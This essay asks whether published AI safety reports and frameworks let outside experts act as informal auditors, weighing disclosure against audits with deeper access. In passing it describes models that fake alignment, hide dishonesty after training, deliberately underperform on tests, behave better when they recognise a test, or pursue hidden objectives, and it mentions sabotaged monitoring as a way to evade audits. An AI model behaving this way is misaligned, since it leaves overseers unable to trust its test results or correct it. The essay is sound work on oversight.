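# Do Published AI Safety Reports Turn Outside Experts into Informal Auditors?

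## What AI developers publish about safety, and what an audit is

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish a long safety report when they release a new model. The company describes the tests it ran, gives the results, and lists the safeguards it has added. The tests check, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such reports.

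Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 is a typical case. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one new model in two versions: Fable, for everybody, and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for organisations that apply for access. The company published a safety report with the release. Two days later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the independent commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through that report section by section, from biological threats to cyberattacks to influence campaigns, and said where he disagreed. He says he has done many of these reviews. His review is a close public reading of the company's description of its own tests, but it leaves open whether anyone has checked that description.

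Some people think that publishing safety reports turns outsiders like Mowshowitz, including researchers, journalists and watchdogs, into unpaid auditors. On this view, disclosure can replace much of the compulsory outside testing that would otherwise be needed. Others answer that a person who sees only what a developer chose to write cannot verify any of it. A third view is that outside readers can do only parts of an auditor's job. Choosing among these views requires looking carefully at what the companies publish and what an auditor does.

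### The report and the framework

A report on a single model is called a model card or, usually if it is longer, a system card. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, is 232 pages long. A card describes the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards at the time of release. The most relevant part here is the section on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm.

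A safety framework is a standing document that applies to all of a developer's frontier models. It states in advance which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what the developer will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities, compared the frameworks of about a dozen companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the frameworks share, including capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards), protection of the model's weights against theft, measures to stop users exploiting a dangerous ability, and conditions under which the company would halt a release.

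Readers learn the most from the framework and the system card by comparing them. For example, an invented developer, Tarn, might set a threshold in its framework for when people with an undergraduate degree in biology, helped by the model, can finish at least 10 of 20 laboratory planning tasks that normally need a specialist. If a model reaches that threshold, Tarn will release it only with a filter that blocks such requests, and only after outside testers have spent two weeks trying to get round the filter. Six months later, Tarn releases a model with a score of 11 in its system card. The reader checks whether Tarn met both conditions and finds that it added the filter but gave the outside testers only four days. A reader with both documents can find this in an afternoon, without special access.

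Real thresholds are usually less precise than Tarn's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions of the same model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, uses two for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the lower one, CB-1, because it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the version before, and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. A reader can make the same comparison as with Tarn, but has to decide what words like "meaningfully" mean instead of checking a count.

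Anthropic also publishes a third kind of document, the risk report. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers several models, takes some account of unreleased ones, and appeared with redactions. The September system card cites it to explain why the company had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models (models that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". Tracing the reasons for such a judgement can therefore mean reading three long documents. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) offers short summaries of the cards for people who will not read that much.

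### From two pages to a legal duty

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should attach a record of one or two pages, much shorter than model cards later became. Mitchell and colleagues were mainly worried about bias. Researchers had discovered only after commercial face recognition systems were in use that the systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. A card would break down a model's performance by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, and list its intended uses, evaluation data and any ethical concerns. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Mitchell and colleagues intended the card for many readers, including policymakers and people harmed by a model, who might use it to seek a remedy. However, the developer fills in the card and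 decides how much to include.

Companies adopted the format but varied in how much they disclosed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, gave examples in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with percentages, but the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware or training method in its technical report on the model. The agency complained that readers cannot tell whether a developer is obscuring information or does not have it. It also traced the term "system card" to Meta in 2022, when it meant a description of a whole product built from several models. Usage has since changed, and The AI Research Center warns in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) that the label is still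 not standard. The same article calls a model card "a structured disclosure, not a certification", a description that applies equally to the longer system cards.

These documents came to include tests for weapons and cyberattacks largely because of promises to governments. In July 2023 seven American companies accepted the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to publish a report on every significant new public release more powerful than the models of the day, covering safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Some of the commitments also called for outside oversight, but PBS pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that they did not settle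 who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

Frameworks came slightly later. Six companies published safety policies for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024) and promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They would define thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable unless mitigated, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. Finally, they promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks,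 so a company can comply by stating that none of them do.

California now requires some of this by law. Under SB 53 (2025), developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which they can do in a system card. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a breach, for at most $1 million per violation. The duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as also having enacted transparency laws for frontier AI.

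The bill was deliberately modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it "very light-touch" and much narrower than the one the governor had vetoed the year before. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The public receives the documents, but verification is left to officials.

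### What an audit is

In an audit, an independent party with access to non-public evidence checks an organisation's claims against a standard. In a financial audit, the familiar kind, an accounting firm compares a company's ledgers with accounting rules and signs an opinion that investors can read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for frontier AI developers and sets out what they would require.

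The auditor has to be independent, which is hard when the company being audited pays for the audit. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms so that a company cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and the industry. The auditor also needs a standard to check against, for which they name the company's stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. At present, much of that standard comes from the company's own policies, since SB 53 holds large developers to frameworks they wrote themselves.

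An audit also involves access to evidence: the inside of the model, the training process, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues insist on this access most and include it in their definition. The auditor then reports a conclusion, along with the audit's scope, the reasoning and the degree of confidence. Outsiders may get a redacted version, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, gets the full one.

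An audit should also have consequences, most of them imposed by someone other than the auditor. A regulator can fine the company, a government department can refuse to buy from it, and an insurer can decline to cover it. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits need standards backed by strong incentives. They also want a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States.

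Most third-party assessments of AI today rest instead on public information and on products that anyone can use, as Brundage and colleagues observe. An informal auditor is an outsider who checks a developer's published claims this way and reports the result, with no contract or special access. She already has several parts of an audit. She is independent of the company, probably more so than an auditor it pays, she has a standard to check against in the company's framework and now in the law, and she can publish whatever she concludes. But she lacks the non-public evidence and any power to make the company respond.

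### The readers and their four tasks

Independent researchers and commentators such as Mowshowitz do much of the close reading. Journalists do some of it and also bring other people's findings to a wider public. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune in September 2026, reported on a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Campaign groups read the documents to advance a cause. PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful models, compared Google's documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the Seoul text in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Rating groups score developers on safety or transparency, mostly from public documents, and publish the scores. None of these readers answers to the developers, but not all of them are neutral, and a campaigner's charge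 needs checking like anyone else's.

A reviewer with access, by contrast, is an outside expert whom a developer lets see non-public material or test a model under special terms. The same organisation can do both kinds of work. For example, METR compares published frameworks from the outside, and it also tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, which cites the results in its system card.

For this purpose, an auditor has four tasks, and an informal auditor may be good at some and very bad at others. Tarn's model is again the example.

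1. Noticing that a document is missing. If Tarn releases the model with no system card, or with one that skips the biology test its framework requires, anyone who knows what Tarn promised can point to the gap. This takes patience and a list of what is due. It takes very little technical knowledge.

2. Checking the reasoning. Suppose the score had been 9 and Tarn had concluded that the model needed no filter. A reader with some statistics would object. On 20 independent tasks with a true success rate near one half, chance alone typically moves the score by about two in either direction, so a 9 is weak evidence that the model is below the line. She can say this without doubting Tarn's figures at all. Some developers make the job easier by laying their argument out in steps. In its August risk report Anthropic breaks its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, and a critic can go after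 any one of them.

3. Checking the document against the underlying evidence. Was the score really 9? The answer is in the raw results, meaning the transcripts, logs and scores behind the summary figure. Whether 9 reflects the model's full ability is a separate matter. It depends on elicitation, the effort that testers make, through tools, prompts and repeated attempts, to bring that ability out. Tarn may have given its volunteers a weak version of the model and a single try. It may have dropped a few awkward sessions. A careful reader can suspect all this and ask about it, but unless Tarn publishes the records or hands them over, she has only Tarn's word.

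4. Bringing about a consequence. Tarn might publish the missing card, correct the conclusion, add the filter or delay the release. A regulator might fine it. Under SB 53 an outsider who finds a breach cannot go to court herself, so she has to persuade the attorney general, or else embarrass the company in front of its customers and staff. The embarrassment may count for more. For the smallest company that the law treats as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

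## The case that published documents create outside checkers

The case for relying on outside readers starts from the lack of other checks. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) calls transparency "the only viable check" on AI companies where binding regulation is absent. California later enacted SB 53, which the law firm Mintz (2025) describes as the country's first law aimed at frontier AI safety, but much of its effect still depends on who reads the documents it requires companies to publish.

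According to Transformer, outside experts can find flaws in a company's testing methods, including honest mistakes. The essay's example is an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and outside experts might have caught it. Nobody can know that, but it is plausible that the people who design a test have trouble seeing what it leaves out.

Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complains in the same essay that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He thinks asking them for information is a small demand, since it wouldn't tell them what to do and would only request what is needed to judge "whether companies are telling the truth". Transformer calls this much lighter-touch than regulation. *Democracy in the Dark* (Kwon, 2025) likewise presents transparency as a middle way between broad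 regulation and none, and compares model cards to nutrition labels on food.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, argued more broadly in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that democratic deliberation about AI is "simply impossible" if the public and even many experts "have no idea what is being built". They had taken opposite sides on the California bill that the governor vetoed that year. They wanted companies to announce major new capabilities when they first observe them, publish the principles they train models to follow, protect whistleblowers, and publish safety cases, which explain why a model will not cause a catastrophe. Scientists and the public would read and respond to the safety cases, which would not need a regulator's approval.

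Kokotajlo argued for outside scrutiny in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. At OpenAI he had often asked colleagues in the cafeteria whether their training methods might produce a model that only pretends to be aligned. Some took the worry seriously and others dismissed it, but academics never heard the argument. He expects harder cases. Suppose a company catches its model being dishonest and trains it on those examples until the warnings stop. The model may have become honest, or just better at hiding its dishonesty. Kokotajlo does not want a few people with a commercial interest in the answer to settle that in private.

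The same conversation contains a small example of what he has in mind. OpenAI researchers had published a paper on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, with a rough plan for aligning very capable systems in an appendix. The host, Nathan Labenz, had read it and could raise an objection from the published paper alone. As he remembered it, the best results came when the strong model was more willing to override its weak teacher, and when people supervise very capable systems, the weak teacher would be humans.

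Developers have made similar arguments. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a legal duty to publish safety frameworks and system cards, so that the public and policymakers can tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024), written partly by Google DeepMind staff, argues that reporting would let outside experts verify developers' safety claims, and that the added scrutiny would push less cautious companies to invest more in safety. Its scheme is narrower than publication, since the reports would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, and only governments would see the commercially sensitive parts.

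Few of these people think disclosure is enough. Kokotajlo wants government to take more decisions away from the companies, Labenz wants compulsory third-party testing as well, and Anthropic calls its proposal an interim step. Ball comes closest to the strong view, because he thinks the next few years should be largely a period of self-governance. But even he relies on whistleblowers, rather than readers, to catch a company that secretly ignores its published plan.

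### How the checking is supposed to work

Outside checking begins when a company publishes a claim. Once Tarn, the invented developer, has published a threshold of 10 tasks out of 20, anyone can hold it to that number. This part is well established, and eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that SB 53 gives it legal force in California. Anthropic's proposal would also make it illegal for a company to lie about following its own framework. However, how strictly a claim binds a company depends on its wording, and a company that expects trouble can choose vague words.

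Specialists then read the parts they know. A virologist can judge whether Tarn's laboratory tasks resemble the hard steps in making a weapon, and a statistician can judge whether 20 tasks are enough. Some direct evidence shows that extra readers contribute new ideas. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, describes how METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their models. METR sent the companies written questions, and the companies could redact their responses. For months only a tiny group inside METR could discuss the material. When a wider range of peers saw it, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. The first readers were professionals with better access than the public has, and they had still missed things. It is still an assumption that a suitable specialist will turn up for every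 part of every document.

Omissions are supposed to be informative too. If Tarn's rivals all publish a score on the biology tasks and Tarn does not, readers may reasonably suspect a bad score, since Tarn would have gained by publishing a good one. But this inference works only if rivals publish, and it fails if Tarn has a good reason to withhold its score, such as not wanting to help weapon-makers. Outsiders do notice gaps, but it is harder for them to work out what a gap means. When Google released a model in 2025 before publishing its safety results, Transformer complained that for weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had done any safety testing.

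Criticism then has to have consequences for the company. Public anger has changed a frontier developer's conduct at least once. In its exit paperwork, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested equity unless they agreed not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and spoke about it, the press reported it, and OpenAI changed the policy. However, the public learned of the clause from a former employee, and reading system cards would not have uncovered it. Criticism of a biology test in a long technical report is unlikely to cause the same outrage.

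The last and most valuable step, if it happens, is that a company expecting expert readers tests more thoroughly and explains itself better before it publishes. Kokotajlo described how this might go. The public raises a worry, the company's press office asks the researchers for an answer, they spend a couple of days writing one, and the company publishes it. As models become more capable, people demand better answers, and a safety case grows from a paragraph to many pages.

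For now this is mostly a prediction. Kokotajlo called it the cycle "that I'm imagining", and Kolt and colleagues wrote about what reporting would do. In comments on a draft report by California's AI working group, the civil-society group CDT (2025) said only that transparency "can" push companies to develop AI more responsibly. A company worried about its readers may also edit its reports more carefully without changing its tests. When METR sent out its questions, company lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and METR received what Planned Obsolescence calls "a Very Official Response".

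A company that expects criticism may also publish less. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, name the fear of criticism and legal liability as a major obstacle to disclosure inside companies. This is a problem for the whole argument, because the embarrassment meant to discipline a company also gives it a reason to disclose less. A legal duty to publish helps because the company can no longer avoid criticism by publishing nothing, though it can still avoid some by publishing only the minimum.

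### Many readers against one auditor

Supporters say readers have several advantages over a single appointed auditor. The most obvious is cost, because neither the developer nor the government pays them, although somebody else usually does. Transformer's main funder, for example, was the foundation Open Philanthropy, which also employed one of the experts Transformer quoted.

Readers also work quickly. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's November system card in two days, whereas METR's report took months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, which spent much of that time extracting information that no system card contained. Still, speed matters because a company can correct a mistake more cheaply in the first week than after six months of sales.

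Variety of expertise matters more, because an audit firm has to decide in advance which specialists to hire, while a published document can reach people nobody would have thought to ask. Similarly, METR had to decide in advance what to ask about and justify each question by its connection to misalignment risk, which left little room to discover anything unexpected. A friend of the METR author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints. Readers of a published document can at least discuss it with anyone from the first day.

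A large and varied readership is also hard to fool. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, argues that a company hiding a forbidden training run might fool "a small group of overstretched government auditors". The public would be harder to fool, because the company could not predict what analyses people would do. But the plan assumes that the public can see nearly all the code, experiments and training records. System cards mostly offer evaluation results and high-level descriptions, which the plan says are much less informative than using the model directly. Much of this advantage is therefore lost today, because readers see results without the evidence behind them.

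Finally, most readers do not depend on the company under review for their next contract, though they can have other ties to the industry. Transformer's essayist rightly disclosed that her partner works at Google DeepMind, but no professional body requires informal auditors to disclose such ties.

### A model card for a child-safety tool

A recent example from outside frontier safety testing shows disclosure working well. Online platforms look for known child sexual abuse images by comparing uploads with the images' digital fingerprints. To filter uploads for new images, they use classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely a picture is to show abuse. Child-protection groups also use classifiers to decide which cases to look at first.

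Until November 2026, the makers of these classifiers published very little about how well they worked. *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, April 2026) described the consequences. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, was also lead author on the paper that first proposed model cards. Some vendors train a classifier on confirmed abuse images. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which can miss abuse where the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Engineers choosing a tool typically could not find out which kind they were buying. As a result, safety teams set the detection threshold (the score at which the program flags an image) in the wrong place and assigned human reviewers badly, and some gave up on the tools altogether.

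François and colleagues blamed the market for the vendors' silence. Fewer than five commercial classifiers existed for new material, so no vendor lost customers by withholding its figures. No vendor wanted to be the first to publish imperfect figures either, because there would be no competitor's figures to compare them with. Since none of them published, a single vendor's failure to do so wasn't evidence of anything.

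OpenAI (2026) broke the pattern on 16 November by releasing a classifier with a model card. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the card. The card gives results for photographs and AI-generated images, and by age, race and sex. It reports that the classifier performs worse on the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. It also explains why the share of flags that are correct can differ greatly between testing and a real platform.

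That last point has large practical effects. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 1,000. On a test set that is half abusive, nearly every flag is right. On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads contain 100 abusive images. The classifier catches 90 of them and flags about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in twelve is right. A platform that knows this in advance can hire enough people to review the flags.

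Eight days after the release, Rodriguez and colleagues, again including Mitchell, drew attention to a more troubling result in the card. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A platform that knows this can lower its threshold or add other safeguards. Buyers can ask OpenAI to investigate and improve, and ask other vendors for the same figure. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no cards.

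This is a success for disclosure, but the experts explained OpenAI's figures without checking them, and OpenAI found the gap itself. Outsiders could hardly have repeated the test, since possessing the images is a crime in most places, and according to ROOST the card calls for shared, independent benchmarking. Camille François, who co-wrote both articles, also had a tie to the project. She is the founding president of ROOST, and OpenAI launched the classifier with an integration into ROOST's free review software. Platforms also have a strong reason to read a classifier's card and to complain if the figures turn out wrong, because they need its error rates every day to use it, whereas hardly anyone needs a frontier model's score on a bioweapons test in that way.

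### Nobody has to read

The first objection to relying on readers is that no one has to read the reports, and those who do choose the parts that interest them. An auditor has to cover everything in an agreed scope, including the dull parts.

Supporters can reply that not everyone has to read everything, because only one person needs to notice a flaw. Suppose each qualified reader has a one in ten chance of spotting a particular flaw, independently of the others. With *n* readers, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 88% for twenty readers and 19% for two. The reply is therefore much stronger for sections that many qualified people read. More readers do not help at all if the flaw is visible only in records that the company has kept private.

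Experts read the child-safety card within days, partly because some of them had been asking for one since April. A section on how a company protects its model weights from theft may have no such audience. Supporters could answer that the company does not know in advance which sections people will read, so it has to be careful in all of them. This may be true of a first report, but after several releases the company can see which sections attract comment.

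Silence from readers is also hard to interpret. If nobody objects to Tarn's biology section, a policymaker cannot tell whether forty experts found it sound or nobody read it. Paying people to work through the neglected sections would help, but it would reduce the savings that made outside readers attractive. In *Disclosure Dilemmas*, an essay prompted by the 2023 White House commitments, Graham warns that even simple disclosure measures have rarely been easy to make work. She thinks they can reduce risks, but only with sustained effort over a long time.

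## The case that reading documents is not auditing

Opponents of relying on readers think that even if every section of every system card found a qualified reader, those readers would not be doing an auditor's job. They argue that an auditor selects the evidence used to test a company's claims, while readers of a system card see only evidence that the developer selected. Readers can therefore test whether the developer's account is consistent, but not whether it is true.

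Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every figure in a model's card is accurate. Tarn's framework, for example, requires a filter once volunteers using the model can finish 10 of 20 laboratory tasks. If the volunteers have a 55% chance of success on each task, they will average 11, but on any single run of the test there is about one chance in four that they finish 9 or fewer. If Tarn runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run falls below the threshold is about 76%, and Tarn can publish only that run and leave out the filter. A reader who compares the published score with the framework will find nothing wrong, but an auditor who asks for all five runs will see the problem in minutes.

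Brundage and colleagues describe the same weakness in real disclosures. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Brundage and colleagues don't think companies can or should publish everything. Details of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon, details of training could help a competitor, and much of the rest means little without an expert to interpret it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company cannot publicly share all the information relevant to its safety work. Companies have an interest in saying this, but even an entirely honest company would have to withhold some information. Brundage and colleagues expect private information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, and partly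 because more capable models may do badly on tests on purpose.

The conclusion of the argument is slightly too strong. Readers can sometimes prove that a claim is false, because two published statements that contradict each other can't both be true. They also learn things from people outside the company. If Tarn's card had promised two weeks of outside testing and one of the testers mentioned on a podcast that they got four days, readers would have reason to doubt the card. But they can't tell from reading that a card is false if the company wrote it carefully and nobody else witnessed the events it describes.

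### What test reports leave out

Some of what readers lack is quite mundane. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, asked what people need to know about an evaluation before they rely on its result. Drawing on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, they settled on six kinds of context:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and for what purpose
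- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- who selected and paid them
- whether anyone reviewed the work, and how readers can send corrections

An audit card would set this out in a standard form, either on its own or inside a system card.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers and outside testers. A report earned 2 points for a full account of an item, 1 for a minimal account and 0 for none. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested and 1.15 for how they had tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. Seven reports specified what resources the evaluators had. Only three gave any details of how a developer chose its testers, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details mostly concerned people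 hired to provide a human score for comparison. No report described what changes to the model would make its findings obsolete.

These scores are nearly two years old, and they measure only reporting. A company could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. Many of the gaps would also be easy to close. Tarn could publish how many days its testers had and who paid them without helping a weapon-maker or a rival. So the study is at least as much a reason to improve disclosure as a reason not to rely on it. Still, Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that even if a card were complete, what the company wrote in it would need to be verified.

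### Anyone can query the model

Once Tarn releases its model, anyone with an account can put questions to it, so outsiders have more than the PDF that the argument has so far assumed. Researchers call this black-box access, meaning that the tester sees the inputs and outputs but nothing in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the actual system. Testers can easily repeat their queries, and the results are "faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This is a good reply to the objection that outsiders lack evidence they selected themselves, since an outsider who writes her own queries has such evidence.

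This evidence is enough for some claims. If Tarn says that its filter blocks requests for help with weapons, and a biologist gets such a request through, the claim is false whatever Tarn's logs contain. If she tries for a weekend and fails, she learns only that the filter withstood one person's weekend of attempts. She also can't check Tarn's biology score while the filter holds, because it hides the ability she would need to measure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that usage limits may stop outsiders from collecting enough results for sound statistics. Outsiders can also test the public product only once it is available to people who want to misuse it.

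In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure whether more queries could make up for shallower access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each network's size, its number of queries and how much of the target model's inner workings it could access. One task, which used 1,650 small classifiers built for the purpose, was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Extra queries and computing power helped more than inside access on that task. Inside access was decisive when the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For detecting lies by four downloadable language models, access to a single hidden layer made the crucial difference, while more queries and computing power helped modestly.

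So outsiders can sometimes make up for limited access with more effort, depending on the claim they are checking. The case of the swapped answers also makes it harder to trust that query results are faithful, because a company could in principle treat testers differently from customers. An outsider with an ordinary account is safer from this than an invited tester, since the company would struggle to identify her. She is less protected against a model that recognises a test and behaves better during it.

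None of these tasks is much like measuring whether a model can help make a weapon. Goyal and colleagues recount an experiment that may be a closer comparison. Teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, and a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### What each degree of access lets people check

A reader who has only the document can spot missing tests and faulty reasoning. If she can also use the public product, she can check claims about the filter and about the model's everyday behaviour. An informal auditor normally can't go further unless the model is one that anyone can download, because outsiders can then often remove its safeguards themselves.

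Developers sometimes lend outside testers a version of the model without safeguards, which the testers can use to check claims about its abilities. For example, they could give new volunteers Tarn's 20 tasks and a model that never refuses, then see whether the volunteers also finish about 11. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), access to a model's inner workings also allows stronger attacks, closer interpretation and additional training, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss.

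Testers need time to use any of this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups got less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

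A new test, however well done, can't show whether Tarn reported its own test honestly. If the new volunteers finish 14 tasks, Tarn may have hidden something, or the new testers may just be better at prompting. Someone has to look at Tarn's raw results to find out. Those results would also show whether Tarn left the filter on during the test, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is. Developers sometimes offer much less than raw results. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which was useful but still required trusting OpenAI.

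Even complete logs cover only the tests that the company ran and kept. To learn whether Tarn followed its framework, a checker needs internal records and interviews with staff. From these she can learn who cut the outside testing from two weeks to four days, and whether anyone objected. She can also learn about systems that the public never sees. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, stresses in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Testing the finished product won't reveal much about either kind of risk.

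### Four levels of assurance

Formal audits also vary in what they can establish. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which take into account the auditors' access, time and right to ask questions.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks, through queries, with the option of switching filters off; some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
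| AAL-2, moderate | Several systems for months, including some of their inner workings; samples of test logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Whether the company ran its tests as described; cherry-picked results; careless safety practices | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, over several years, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware |
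| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, through several separate teams with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, there were few AAL-1 audits and none at higher levels. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given heavy investment. They roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year above that.

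The levels show that the distinction between readers and auditors is less clear than the opposing argument implies. At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value, and Brundage and colleagues admit that some other industries would not call such work an audit. An AAL-1 auditor might well miss Tarn's trick of publishing its lowest score. Catching that kind of thing reliably requires AAL-2, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests and examine its logs. So the argument counts against much formal testing as well as informal auditors, who rank lower still because they can't switch off the filters.

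Another reason to go beyond AAL-1 is that an accurate audit of one product can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Developers run many versions of their models at once, with different filters, tools and customers, and they change the settings often. A reader could confirm every line of Tarn's card without learning that Tarn's staff use a stronger model with no filter.

### Unearned confidence

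Some worry that a long report misleads readers. A legislator who skims a card as long as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 may think that somebody has verified its contents. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers are short of time and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues also warn that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation "actively misleading".

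However, their warning is about selection, not length. A long report may even mislead fewer people than a short one, because it gives critics more to examine. The charge that long reports mislead people is plausible but unproven. Researchers could investigate it by giving people longer and shorter reports of the same tests and comparing how much they trust the model afterwards.

This concern also applies to weak formal audits, possibly with more force. Auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard for years before they collapsed in fraud scandals. Brundage and colleagues cite both as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes a clean audit rules out fraud but auditors have promised much less. Readers have a reason to doubt Anthropic's system card because they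 know Anthropic wrote it. An auditor's signature takes away that reason, so a bad audit could do more harm than a bad card.

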